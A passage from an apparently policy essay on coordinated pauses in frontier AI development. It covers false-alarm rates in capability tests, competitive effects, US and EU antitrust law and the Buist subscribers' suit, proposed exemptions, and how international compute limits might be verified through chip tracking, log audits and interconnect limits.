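A mistaken test result is much more disruptive under coordinated pausing, because it stops several companies instead of one. Suppose five developers test a total of 30 harmless models a year, and each model has a 5% chance of failing by mistake. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, and on average there would be 1.5 a year. If each led to a two-month pause, false alarms would stop the industry for about three months a year.

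If a pause requires a model to fail two independent tests, the chance of a false alarm drops to 0.25% per model, or roughly one every 13 years. But requiring two failures would also miss more of the dangerous models. If each test catches 90% of them, only 81% would fail both. In practice, two tests of the same model often give the same wrong result, so the second test would reduce false alarms by less than this.

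One compromise is to let a single failed test start a short pause and require a second failure to extend it. One mistaken result would then cause only a short delay, and a dangerous model would not be available during the retest. Frequent false alarms could still lead people to stop taking the warnings seriously.

Developers might also trigger a pause dishonestly. Alaga and Schuett worried that a leading developer could do this to hold up its competitors, and that a developer that had fallen behind could do it to catch up. They suggest transparent evaluations and protection for whistleblowers. A mutual auditor would make a dishonest pause harder to trigger because the developers wouldn't run the tests themselves, but it would not stop a developer from training a dangerous model to pass.

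### Advantage to the leader

A pause can favour whoever is ahead even if every developer keeps to it. If developer A leads by three months and everyone stops training for six months, A still leads by three months afterwards, and it has had the best product on the market for six months longer.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, objected to Anthropic's position on similar grounds in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. He argued that anyone who wants to slow self-improving AI should forbid the leading developer to use its best model for frontier research, while giving everyone else access to it. He wrote that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. But it wouldn't stop for long, because the second-placed developer could use the leader's model to build a better one, and the ban would then pass to that developer. Howard's rule would spread power more evenly, which is what he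 mainly wants, but it might not slow progress much.

Coordinated pausing can put the leading developer at a disadvantage. Its model is often the most capable and so is likely to fail a dangerous-capability test first, which means the developer loses access to its market. Rivals might be able to continue because their weaker models aren't similar enough to fall under the pause. The definition of "similar" therefore affects competition as well as safety, and each developer has a reason to argue for the definition that suits it.

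### Developers outside the agreement

A company that doesn't join an agreement to pause can use the time to catch up. Amodei accepts that the American lead over China limits how much democratic countries can slow down.

The limit is fairly simple to calculate. Suppose the members lead by *L* months and slow to a fraction *r* of their normal speed, while outsiders continue at full speed. The outsiders gain 1 − *r* months on them every month, so the lead lasts

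*L*/(1 − *r*) months

Members with a six-month lead can pause fully for six months or work at half speed for 12. Either way, they end up six months behind their original schedule, because at half speed they make six months of progress in 12. The total delay can't exceed the lead. To gain the year or two that Amodei hopes for, the members would need a lead at least that long, or China's participation.

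This assumes that outsiders don't depend on the members. If outsiders learn from the members' published research or distill the members' models, a slowdown would hold them back too, and the lead would last longer. Efforts to prevent distillation could therefore make a pause more practical, even if companies make them for commercial reasons.

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought the concern about China was overblown. They expected pauses to be short, American export controls to limit China's access to advanced chips, and fear of the Communist Party to discourage Chinese companies from building frontier language models. The argument about fear of the Party has become less convincing, as Chinese open-weight models have been closing the gap. The argument that pauses would be short still applies to a pause of a few weeks to fix a particular problem, but not to one that lasts until researchers have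 solved alignment.

### Commercial motives

Anthropic called for a conditional pause days after it reportedly filed confidentially to go public at a valuation near $1 trillion, as Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out. A company about to sell shares might want investors to think its technology is powerful enough to need restraining. In September, David Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

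Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, rejected this kind of suspicion in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), writing that everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. That is believable, since over a thousand employees had easier ways to promote their companies. But sincere people can support a policy that benefits their employer, so their motives don't determine whether the policy is good.

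Decisions that hurt a company commercially are better evidence of its intentions. Altman said in September that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, and in November Anthropic delayed releases and training without an agreement. Both decisions count against the idea that the companies' concern about safety was only marketing, but they don't show that either company would accept a long pause, which would cost far more.

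### Private companies and a public decision

If the developers did agree, a handful of companies would decide how soon everyone else gets a technology that might cure diseases or put people out of work. Alaga and Schuett think democratic institutions need to be involved if a model seriously threatens public safety. Only the legally required version of their pausing scheme gives an elected government's regulator a role in deciding whether to pause.

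Some of the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* agree. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that democratic processes should determine the pace of AI, and that this is impossible unless the public knows what companies are training and using internally. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation now because she thought the risks were too serious for voluntary commitments.

A defender of joint pauses could reply that companies already make this decision without a public vote whenever they release a model, and that people who never use the model can suffer if it goes wrong. If a private company may decide to release a model, it seems odd to object only when it decides to wait.

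But in a joint pause, unlike a single company's delay, a hospital that wants a better model can't turn to a competitor, and it can't vote the developers out. The objection grows stronger the longer the pause lasts. A pause of a few weeks to fix a flaw that several models share is much like a product recall, while a pause of several years would be a major public policy.

Developers could reduce the problem by writing an expiry date into their agreement. They might pause for up to 60 days on an auditor's finding, publish the reasons, and resume unless a public authority ordered them to stay paused. They could then respond to a danger before a government was ready to, but they couldn't keep a technology from the public indefinitely by themselves. This would require a public authority with the legal power to extend the pause, and the US government doesn't clearly have that power.

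## Antitrust law and joint decisions not to release

Developers that agreed among themselves to hold back their models might be breaking the law. US antitrust law generally bars competitors from agreeing to supply less, and a joint pause is an agreement to supply less for a while.

Two oil companies deciding whether to cut production face much the same payoffs as the two developers in the earlier example. Both would earn more if both produced less, but each is tempted to undercut the other. Antitrust law keeps them in that position by forbidding them to agree on cuts, because competition gives their customers cheaper fuel. A race to release dangerous models doesn't benefit outsiders in the same way.

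### What section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains somebody, so courts read this as banning only unreasonable restraints.

A plaintiff has to prove an agreement. A company that decides alone to hold back a model doesn't violate section 1, even if its customers badly want the model. Rivals that watch each other and independently make the same choice don't violate it either, as Felstead notes, citing the Supreme Court in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). But an unwritten shared understanding counts as an agreement, and a court can infer one from what the companies said and did.

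On this view, Anthropic's autumn delay is legally safe because it didn't depend on what anyone else did. Its conditional pause is legally riskier, because if a rival replied that it agreed and then paused, a court could treat Anthropic's statement as an offer and the rival's reply as an acceptance.

According to *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), OpenAI's charter raises a similar problem. The company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, and their arrangement might count as an agreement to restrict output.

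Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, or *per se*, without considering any justification. These normally include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, examining the market and weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A per se case is much easier to win, because the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the agreement damaged competition.

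The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and customers can all sue, and the Justice Department can also bring criminal charges. Customers who win collect treble damages, which are three times their losses. Suppose four developers have 20 million American subscribers between them, and a jury finds that an illegal six-month pause reduced the value of each subscription by $2 a month. The subscribers would have lost $240 million, so the developers would owe them $720 million.

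### Two Supreme Court precedents

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the association that runs American college sports had limited how many football games its members could show on television. The Supreme Court said that when competitors agree to fix prices or limit output, courts ordinarily condemn the agreement per se, because it is so likely to harm competition. A joint pause looks like an output limit, since the companies agree not to develop or sell something their customers want.

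The Court didn't apply the per se rule to the television plan, however. It used the rule of reason, because teams have to agree on rules and schedules to have any games to sell, but the association still lost. AI developers would struggle to use the same exception, because a company can build a model without help from its rivals. They might do better to argue that judges have too little experience with safety pauses to condemn them outright, since courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule for that reason too.

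Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had banned its members from competing on price. It argued that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, so the association couldn't defend itself by arguing that competition was too dangerous in its industry.

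The engineers' argument is uncomfortably similar to the case for a joint pause. In both, competitors say that competition makes them cut corners and that this will harm the public. One difference is that the engineers banned price competition on every project, simple or complicated, whereas coordinated pausing applies only after a model fails a test. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that a court might also be more lenient because the risks of frontier AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people who aren't party to any transaction. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, so developers shouldn't count on leniency.

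Developers could try to show that a pause helps competition itself, perhaps because more customers will buy AI if they trust it. This argument is plausible for a short pause to fix a known flaw, but much less convincing for a long pause meant to protect people who don't buy AI.

### The four kinds of pause

Suppose again that developer A's model fails a test of whether it helps with biological weapons, and that developers B and C have similar models. Felstead finds that the legal risk depends on which version of coordinated pausing the developers use.

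Developers face little antitrust risk if each decides for itself whether to pause, even if the public is pressing all three to stop. But the decisions must be separate. If the chief executives agreed privately beforehand, calling the pause voluntary wouldn't protect them.

A pausing agreement carries the most legal risk. A, B and C would be signing a contract to limit their own research and sales, and a court might well hold it illegal per se. They might also be unable to enforce it. If C kept training and A sued to collect the agreed penalty, C could argue that the contract was illegal.

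A shared auditor is easier to defend, because each company signs only with the auditor. But if A failed the audit, B's model would still come off the market, and each company would presumably sign because it expected the others to. Courts sometimes treat separate contracts with the same organiser as a single "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy. Felstead thinks developers would have a better argument for the rule of reason if the auditor were independent and used objective tests that left it no discretion. That may be hard because test results are often ambiguous.

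A pause that the law requires doesn't violate antitrust law at all, since the companies are obeying the government and not each other.

In his article on joint pauses, Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work also prove that an agreement exists and show its terms. Developers have to commit to the pause, notify one another when a model fails, check that everyone has stopped and punish anyone who hasn't. As in a cartel, monitoring and punishment are needed because each member is tempted to cheat. A vague understanding would be harder to prove in court but also less likely to hold.

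### Sharing test results

Developers can legally do far more together if none of them promises to withhold a model. For example, developer A can probably tell developer B that A's model failed a test and explain how the test works, as long as B then tests its own model and decides alone what to do. In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott (2026), who was the FTC's general counsel from 2018 to 2021, argues that shared testing methods, incident reporting and safety baselines ordinarily help competition.

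The conversation becomes riskier if A adds that it will delay its launch until March and asks about B's plans. Release dates and prices are commercially sensitive, and rivals that exchange them can slow down together without explicitly agreeing to. Developers could share test results through an independent organisation that leaves out the release dates.

Testing a rival's unreleased model is harder, because access may reveal how good the rival's next product is. Felstead suggests this may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025. Neither company has confirmed that, and both also had commercial reasons to keep unreleased models to themselves.

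Government lawyers are watching even fairly modest cooperation between AI developers. In April 2026, after reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese distillation, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said his team monitors such cooperation. He was open to "creative solutions" but wanted to keep cracking down on unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) noted that some antitrust experts also saw a risk in Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview with companies including Google and Microsoft for defensive security work.

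Sharing test results might be enough to persuade developers to withhold a model if they are in an assurance game, but not if they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Amodei's request for a waiver

In September's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that it would help if the US government mediated, or at least enabled, talks between developers. He didn't think officials needed to take part, but he wanted them to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). OpenAI was already working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

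Amodei and Altman could both be right, depending on what the companies discuss. The companies probably don't need permission to compare safety tests, but they would take a serious antitrust risk if they agreed on how fast to improve their models.

It is also unclear who could issue the waiver. The Justice Department and the FTC can promise not to sue, but they can't stop subscribers or states from suing. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their scheme to prop up petrol prices, and the Supreme Court held that this informal approval gave them no immunity. So the state lawmakers' letter asking developers for a joint pacing framework gave the companies no legal protection for setting one up.

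### The subscribers' suit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They say the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States, and are asking for treble damages and an injunction.

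The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* rely on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint says that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as the acceptance. They also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent. Using a waiver request as evidence could discourage other companies from asking whether a plan is legal before they carry it out.

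The subscribers object to rivals replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

The subscribers who sued may struggle to show what the companies agreed to. Elon Musk replied to the essay with "Dario is right", which isn't a promise to delay any particular model. Altman wrote that OpenAI needed to pace the frontier too, but the commitment he matched was to let in outside evaluators, which doesn't reduce output. The subscribers must also show that they lost something. Anthropic later delayed a release, but it announced the delay more than two months after they sued and presented the decision as its own.

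Further talks could give the plaintiffs better evidence. If the companies had discussed release dates during their private safety work, a court could order them to hand over the records.

No ruling in the case had been reported by early December. If the subscribers won an injunction, a judge could end a joint pause that every developer and auditor wanted to continue. The order would presumably forbid only the agreement, so each developer could still decide on its own not to release a model.

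### Guidelines and review letters

The quickest remedy would be for the antitrust agencies to explain what they consider legal. They issued guidelines for collaborations in general in 2000, but withdrew them in December 2024 without a replacement. On 23 February 2026 they opened a joint inquiry into writing new ones, and in July they were still working on them, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

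The old guidelines wouldn't have helped much with a pause. They offered "safety zones" for collaborations whose members had no more than 20% of the market between them, or for research projects with at least three independent competitors. Four or five leading developers would have far more than 20% of the market, and if every frontier developer joined, no independent competitors would be left.

Several groups asked the agencies to protect AI safety work in the new version. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, wants a safe harbour for cooperation on both safety and security. Abbott wants one for testing and technical standards, because he thinks uncertainty deters companies from starting useful projects. But he would exclude "naked" agreements on output, meaning those that serve no legitimate joint project. He argues for tolerance because collaboration often gives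 customers more and better products, but a pause does the opposite in the short run.

A developer could also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan. The department would reply that it doesn't intend to sue, that it does, or that it won't say. Even if it doesn't intend to sue now, it could still sue later. Felstead thinks developers may have avoided asking because a refusal to answer would leave them worse off. A review would at least suit a narrow plan, such as a shared auditor with a 60-day limit on pauses. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave developers more room for joint safety work than one might think from the dispute over a waiver.

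Neither guidelines nor letters bind private plaintiffs, so the developers in the earlier example could owe their subscribers $720 million even with the Justice Department's approval.

### Changing the law, or using an old one

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research, production and testing. Courts must judge a covered project under the rule of reason, and participants who have notified the agencies owe only actual damages if they lose. That would reduce the damages in the example from $720 million to $240 million. A joint programme to test models for dangerous capabilities would probably qualify.

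A pause probably wouldn't qualify for the Act's protection, because the Act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a member's products. Felstead suggests amending it to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, provided the process is transparent, time-limited and open to review. Developers would then avoid the per se rule, but they could still lose under the rule of reason if a judge followed *Professional Engineers* and refused to count safety as a benefit. To prevent that, Congress would need to say explicitly that safety counts.

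The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 created an antitrust exemption for companies that exchange information about cyber threats. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed something similar for AI developers in July 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Such an exemption would let one developer warn another about a new jailbreak without fear of an antitrust lawsuit, but it wouldn't let them agree to stop selling their models.

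The president may already have a stronger tool in section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets him approve voluntary agreements between companies that help provide for national defence. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Companies in an approved agreement then have a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones. The federal government used section 708 during the Covid-19 pandemic to let medical suppliers coordinate. A pause prompted by concern about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure would fit the Act fairly well, but one prompted by concern about automated AI research might be harder to justify as national defence.

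Congress could instead order developers to stop when their models cross a dangerous threshold. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, but the least likely in the near term.

| Remedy | Who has to act | Does it cover a joint pause? | Does it protect against private suits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New guidelines | The Justice Department and the FTC | Only if they choose to include it | No |
| Review letter | The Justice Department | If it approves the plan | No |
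| Research Act as it stands | The developers, by notifying the agencies | Probably not | Partly, for joint research and testing |
| Research Act with an amendment | Congress | Yes, within limits | Partly, by limiting damages |
| Exemption for sharing threat information | Congress | No | Yes, for the exchanges it covers |
| Defense Production Act agreement | The president and the attorney general | Possibly | Yes, if the companies follow its terms |
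| Legal duty to pause | Congress | Yes | Yes |

### European competition law

An American antitrust exemption wouldn't protect developers with European customers from EU competition law. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, the European Commission stopped granting exemptions to individual agreements in 2004, and its only informal safe harbour for standards that competitors set together covers sustainability. Companies now have to judge for themselves whether an agreement is legal.

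EU law allows some restrictive agreements that promote technical or economic progress, but only if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable, and the companies don't eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products. A joint pause by every leading developer could easily fail that last condition. A two-week pause to fix a shared vulnerability would have a better chance than an open-ended one.

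### The case against an exemption

Most of the antitrust experts polled in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. The Chamber, a business lobby, quoted them anonymously and did not report vote counts, so the poll is better evidence of the range of their arguments than of how many experts hold each one.

One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. This is a serious concern with a pause, which could be profitable even if it did nothing for safety. Companies that don't care about safety might therefore agree to one. Suppose four developers each spend $1 billion a month training their next models. If they all stop for six months, each saves up to $6 billion while it keeps selling its current model, and none has to worry that another will release a better one.

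Another expert didn't want agencies or courts to weigh safety against competition at all, because they have no special knowledge of AI risk and because, if safety can justify a restraint, other industries will ask them to accept jobs or the environment as justifications too. This expert preferred guidance to an exemption because agencies can withdraw guidance more easily once it is out of date. A third thought that developers had already shown they couldn't be trusted with safety and should be regulated in advance.

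Hostility to an antitrust exemption crosses party lines. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate free of antitrust law. The Trump administration called the companies' bid "moat-digging", an attempt to protect themselves from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

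Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies asking for both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions. Ferguson isn't against guidance in general, since he dissented when the FTC withdrew the old guidelines. The two requests are compatible, however, because a law may take years, and a developer that fears an accident within months could reasonably want permission to coordinate in the meantime.

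The harder question for supporters of an antitrust exemption is how to stop companies from abusing it. Congress could forbid the companies to discuss prices, require an outside finding of danger before any pause, and have a public official approve each extension. Each safeguard would take some of the decision away from the developers. With all of them in place, the exemption would work much like a legal duty to pause, except that a developer could still refuse to take part.

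## Agreements across borders and how compliance would be checked

A legal duty to pause binds only the developers a government can reach. Congress can order a company in San Francisco to stop training and can keep a foreign company's app off the US market, but it can't stop a company in Hangzhou from training a model and publishing the weights. A pause agreed among American developers wouldn't bind the company in Hangzhou either.

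### Foreign developers and downloadable weights

How much this matters depends on how far behind the foreign developers are. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. So if an American developer withholds a model because of a dangerous ability, anyone may be able to download a model with a similar ability within a year. The gap can be smaller for a particular ability, and two evaluations in the summer suggested it had already closed in cybersecurity.

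American companies use these models too. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer-service agent relied heavily on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, because it was good, fast and cheap. The US government could ban American companies from running such models, but criminals who had downloaded the weights would ignore it.

A head start of a few months can still be useful. In its first weeks with selected partners, Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic said patching them had become the bottleneck. If software makers fix those flaws before a comparable open model arrives, attackers will have less to exploit. Seven months is much less useful against biological weapons, because new vaccines and other defences usually take longer.

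To do more than buy time, the United States would need an agreement with other countries, above all China, and a way to check that they were complying.

### What inspectors would have to check

Suppose the United States and China agree that for one year no developer in either country will use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Inspectors would need to know where the advanced chips are and what they are being used for. They would also need to watch for new models trained in breach of the agreement.

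Published weights are the easiest to check because anyone can download and test them, though they don't show exactly how much compute was used to train them. A model that a company uses only internally could go completely unnoticed.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, worked through how each country might check on the other. They would track chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because few factories make advanced chips and because a developer can spread a training run over many sites. The simplest version works like this:

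1. Each country declares its AI chips and their locations.
2. Inspectors visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leaves.
3. Other inspectors monitor the chip factories, so that every new chip goes on the register.

Governments could start this immediately, but they would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres. Alternatively, chips could prove their own locations remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Because no signal travels faster than light,

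distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Delaying the reply can make the chip look further away but not closer.

The weak point is the secret key. A government that extracted it could put it in a cheap device near the server and move the real chip elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering before anyone could rely on this method.

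Neither method detects a chip that was never registered. That problem may grow, because China is building its own chip industry. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks it is probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Chinese factories would be harder for outsiders to monitor than the few foreign ones that make most advanced chips today.

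### Accounting for what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check the data centre's records of what it used them for:

1. The data centre logs every job and saves copies of any model in training at regular intervals.
2. Inspectors choose parts of the log at random and re-run them in a data centre that both countries trust.
3. They compare the results with the log.
4. They add up the chip-hours they can't account for and check that the total is too small for a forbidden training run.

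At the speed assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors would have to account for at least 92% of them to rule out a run of that size.

Random checks reduce the work of verifying a data centre's log. If the data centre falsified 8% of the log, re-running 50 randomly chosen parts would have about a 98% chance of exposing at least one false entry (1 − 0.92⁵⁰).

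Distributed training is a bigger problem, because ten data centres of this size that each left only 1% of their time unexplained would together have 88 million unexplained chip-hours. That would be enough for a forbidden run if they could train one model jointly. Inspectors would also have to account for more of each data centre's time as training methods improved. If efficiency tripled in a year, 23 million chip-hours would produce the same capabilities, and inspectors would have to account for more than 97% of a single data centre's time.

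The two countries would also need a place to do the re-runs. Neither would want to hand its developers' code and weights to the other, and Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted facility "a tall order". Military work would be even harder to inspect. Fudan University points out that in May 2026 the US Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies to use their AI on its classified networks.

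### Slowing the connections between chips

Inspectors could instead make a large training run impractical by dividing a data centre's chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The data centre could still serve users, because text requires sending little data. But training a model across many groups would be too slow, because the chips must keep exchanging updates to the model's parameters.

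One full exchange for a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 200 gigabytes. Sending it over a connection limited to one megabyte per second would take more than two days, and training needs many thousands of exchanges. The same connection could carry text to about 5,000 users at once. A group of 128 chips working alone would need about 62 years to reach 10²⁶ operations.

Scher and Thiergart find this method especially promising because inspectors wouldn't need to see any code and engineers would have to make only minor changes to existing equipment. But researchers are looking for ways to train with fewer and smaller exchanges. Developers also now improve models through reinforcement learning, which uses much of its computing to generate text. A limit designed to permit text generation would restrict this kind of training less than others.

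An agreement could also allow the release of models that pass certain tests. Each country would then want to know that the other had tested the same model it released. Some chips can create a sealed environment that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps the weights secret. Inspectors could test a model there and confirm that its weights match those of the model in public use. But existing chips may not withstand an attack by a determined government, and even a perfectly secure test is of little use if it measures the wrong thing.

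Most of these methods need years of research first. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need much less research, and Scher and Thiergart think they would probably work well. A large secret training run needs many skilled people, any of whom might talk, though talking would be much riskier for an engineer in an authoritarian country.

### Detecting a violation and verifying compliance

Anthropic's June essay calls detectability "a lower standard than verifiability". Detecting a violation requires evidence that somebody cheated, while verifying compliance requires confidence that nobody did. Finding no evidence justifies that confidence only if inspectors would probably have found some had anyone cheated.

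Suppose American officials think there is a 20% chance that China is secretly training a forbidden model. If their intelligence agencies would detect such training 30% of the time, and they detect nothing, the officials' estimate should fall only to 15%. If inspectors would detect it 90% of the time, finding nothing should lower the estimate from 20% to about 2%.

Anthropic says it would pause only if others did so verifiably, so it needs the higher standard. But it considers even detection much harder for AI than for other technologies, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo and uses general-purpose equipment.

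### The comparison with the missile treaty

Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 as evidence that countries can verify a difficult agreement. The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and each had inspectors stationed outside one of the other's missile factories.

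Anthropic says such arrangements took decades to build, and "we don't have that long". This is partly right. The INF negotiations took about six years, but they followed more than a decade of earlier arms talks. An agreement based on simple physical inspections of data centres might take governments only a few years.

The larger difference is in what inspectors have to look for. A banned missile was big and had no innocent use, so finding one was enough to prove a violation. AI chips would still be legal during a pause, so inspectors would have to work out what they were being used for. Fudan University adds that missiles change slowly, whereas developers update their models within months or weeks, so an agreement could be out of date before anyone signed it. That is a strong objection to a treaty about particular models, but a weaker one to a treaty about chips, which developers need for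 any model.

Fudan also argues that no pause could cover the thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups working on AI. Whether it would need to depends on the size of the training runs it forbids. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million, which few of those groups could afford. Many could afford a run of 10²⁴ operations, at $1.4 million.

Inspections under the INF Treaty stopped in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty. The Americans believed they had detected a violation but couldn't make Russia comply. President Trump also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build missiles that the United States could not. An AI agreement between two countries could fail for the same reason if a third country caught up.

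### Altman's international forum

In the Financial Times in July 2026, Sam Altman proposed an international body for AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the United States would lead it, and government representatives and independent experts would take part. It would set standards, analyse models' capabilities and dangers, and give countries and companies that follow the rules access to the technology. Altman hoped it would also protect against the commercial pressures behind "unsafe racing".

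The forum would certify countries and companies, and Axios described access to frontier models and markets as the forum's leverage. A country without a frontier developer would have a reason to adopt the standards, because it would get the best American models in return. A developer that broke the standards could lose its customers in every member country.

This leverage is weakest against China, which has its own developers. China might not be a member of the forum, which OpenAI's Chris Lehane described at the G7 summit in June as a space for democratic countries (Semafor, *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*, 2026). China can also offer other countries an alternative. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that Beijing was courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. If Chinese models are seven months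 behind, a country that refuses Altman's terms and uses them instead gives up about seven months of progress.

Washington weakened the offer in June, when its export-control letter led Anthropic to cut off Fable 5's users everywhere, though they hadn't broken any rule. A government has less reason to accept conditions in exchange for access it could lose this way. It is also unclear who would withhold anything from the United States if an American developer broke the standards.

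Altman did not specify how enforcement would work. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* argues that international financial standards worked because somebody enforced them. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, blacklists countries that ignore them. National regulators impose the capital requirements that the Basel Committee writes for banks. A forum for AI could work similarly if each member made certification a condition of selling a model in its market.

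### What the nuclear agency can and cannot do

One body Altman cites as a model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Its inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons aren't diverting material from civilian use. If they find a breach, the agency's board can report the country to the United Nations Security Council. But the IAEA can't close a plant, and only the country's own government can do that without force.

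The IAEA found North Korea in breach of its obligations in 1993. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The inspectors gave other countries years of warning, but they failed to use it to stop the programme.

An AI equivalent of the IAEA would also have trouble enforcing its rules through the Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any action. The Council could act against a small country that broke the rules, but not against the two countries with the leading developers. The IAEA has always had a version of this problem. It inspected civilian programmes elsewhere while the United States and the Soviet Union built up their arsenals.

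AI inspectors would also have less time than nuclear inspectors. The IAEA aims to discover missing plutonium within about a month if it's in a form that a country could quickly turn into a weapon. A data centre with a million chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about three days, so occasional visits wouldn't be enough.

### China's control over releases

Under Chinese rules in force since August 2023, a company offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. No US law requires this. In practice, companies wait for the regulator's approval before they launch. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

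The assessment mostly tests the content of a model's answers. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 kinds of risk, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". To meet it, a developer has to put at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions to the model and show that 90% of the answers are acceptable. A model could pass easily and still be able to help someone carry out a cyberattack.

The rules also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so a developer can apparently use a model internally, or publish its weights for users abroad, without registering. China's regulator can suspend a hosted service, but neither it nor an American agency can recall downloaded weights.

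China has officials who are used to blocking releases, which would help if it ever agreed to international limits. To enforce those limits, they would need different tests and authority over published weights.

China has asked for more international rules than the United States has. It proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025 and called for global governance again in July 2026. China gives up little by making these calls while Washington refuses, so they are weak evidence of which restrictions it would accept.

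### Talks between Washington and Beijing

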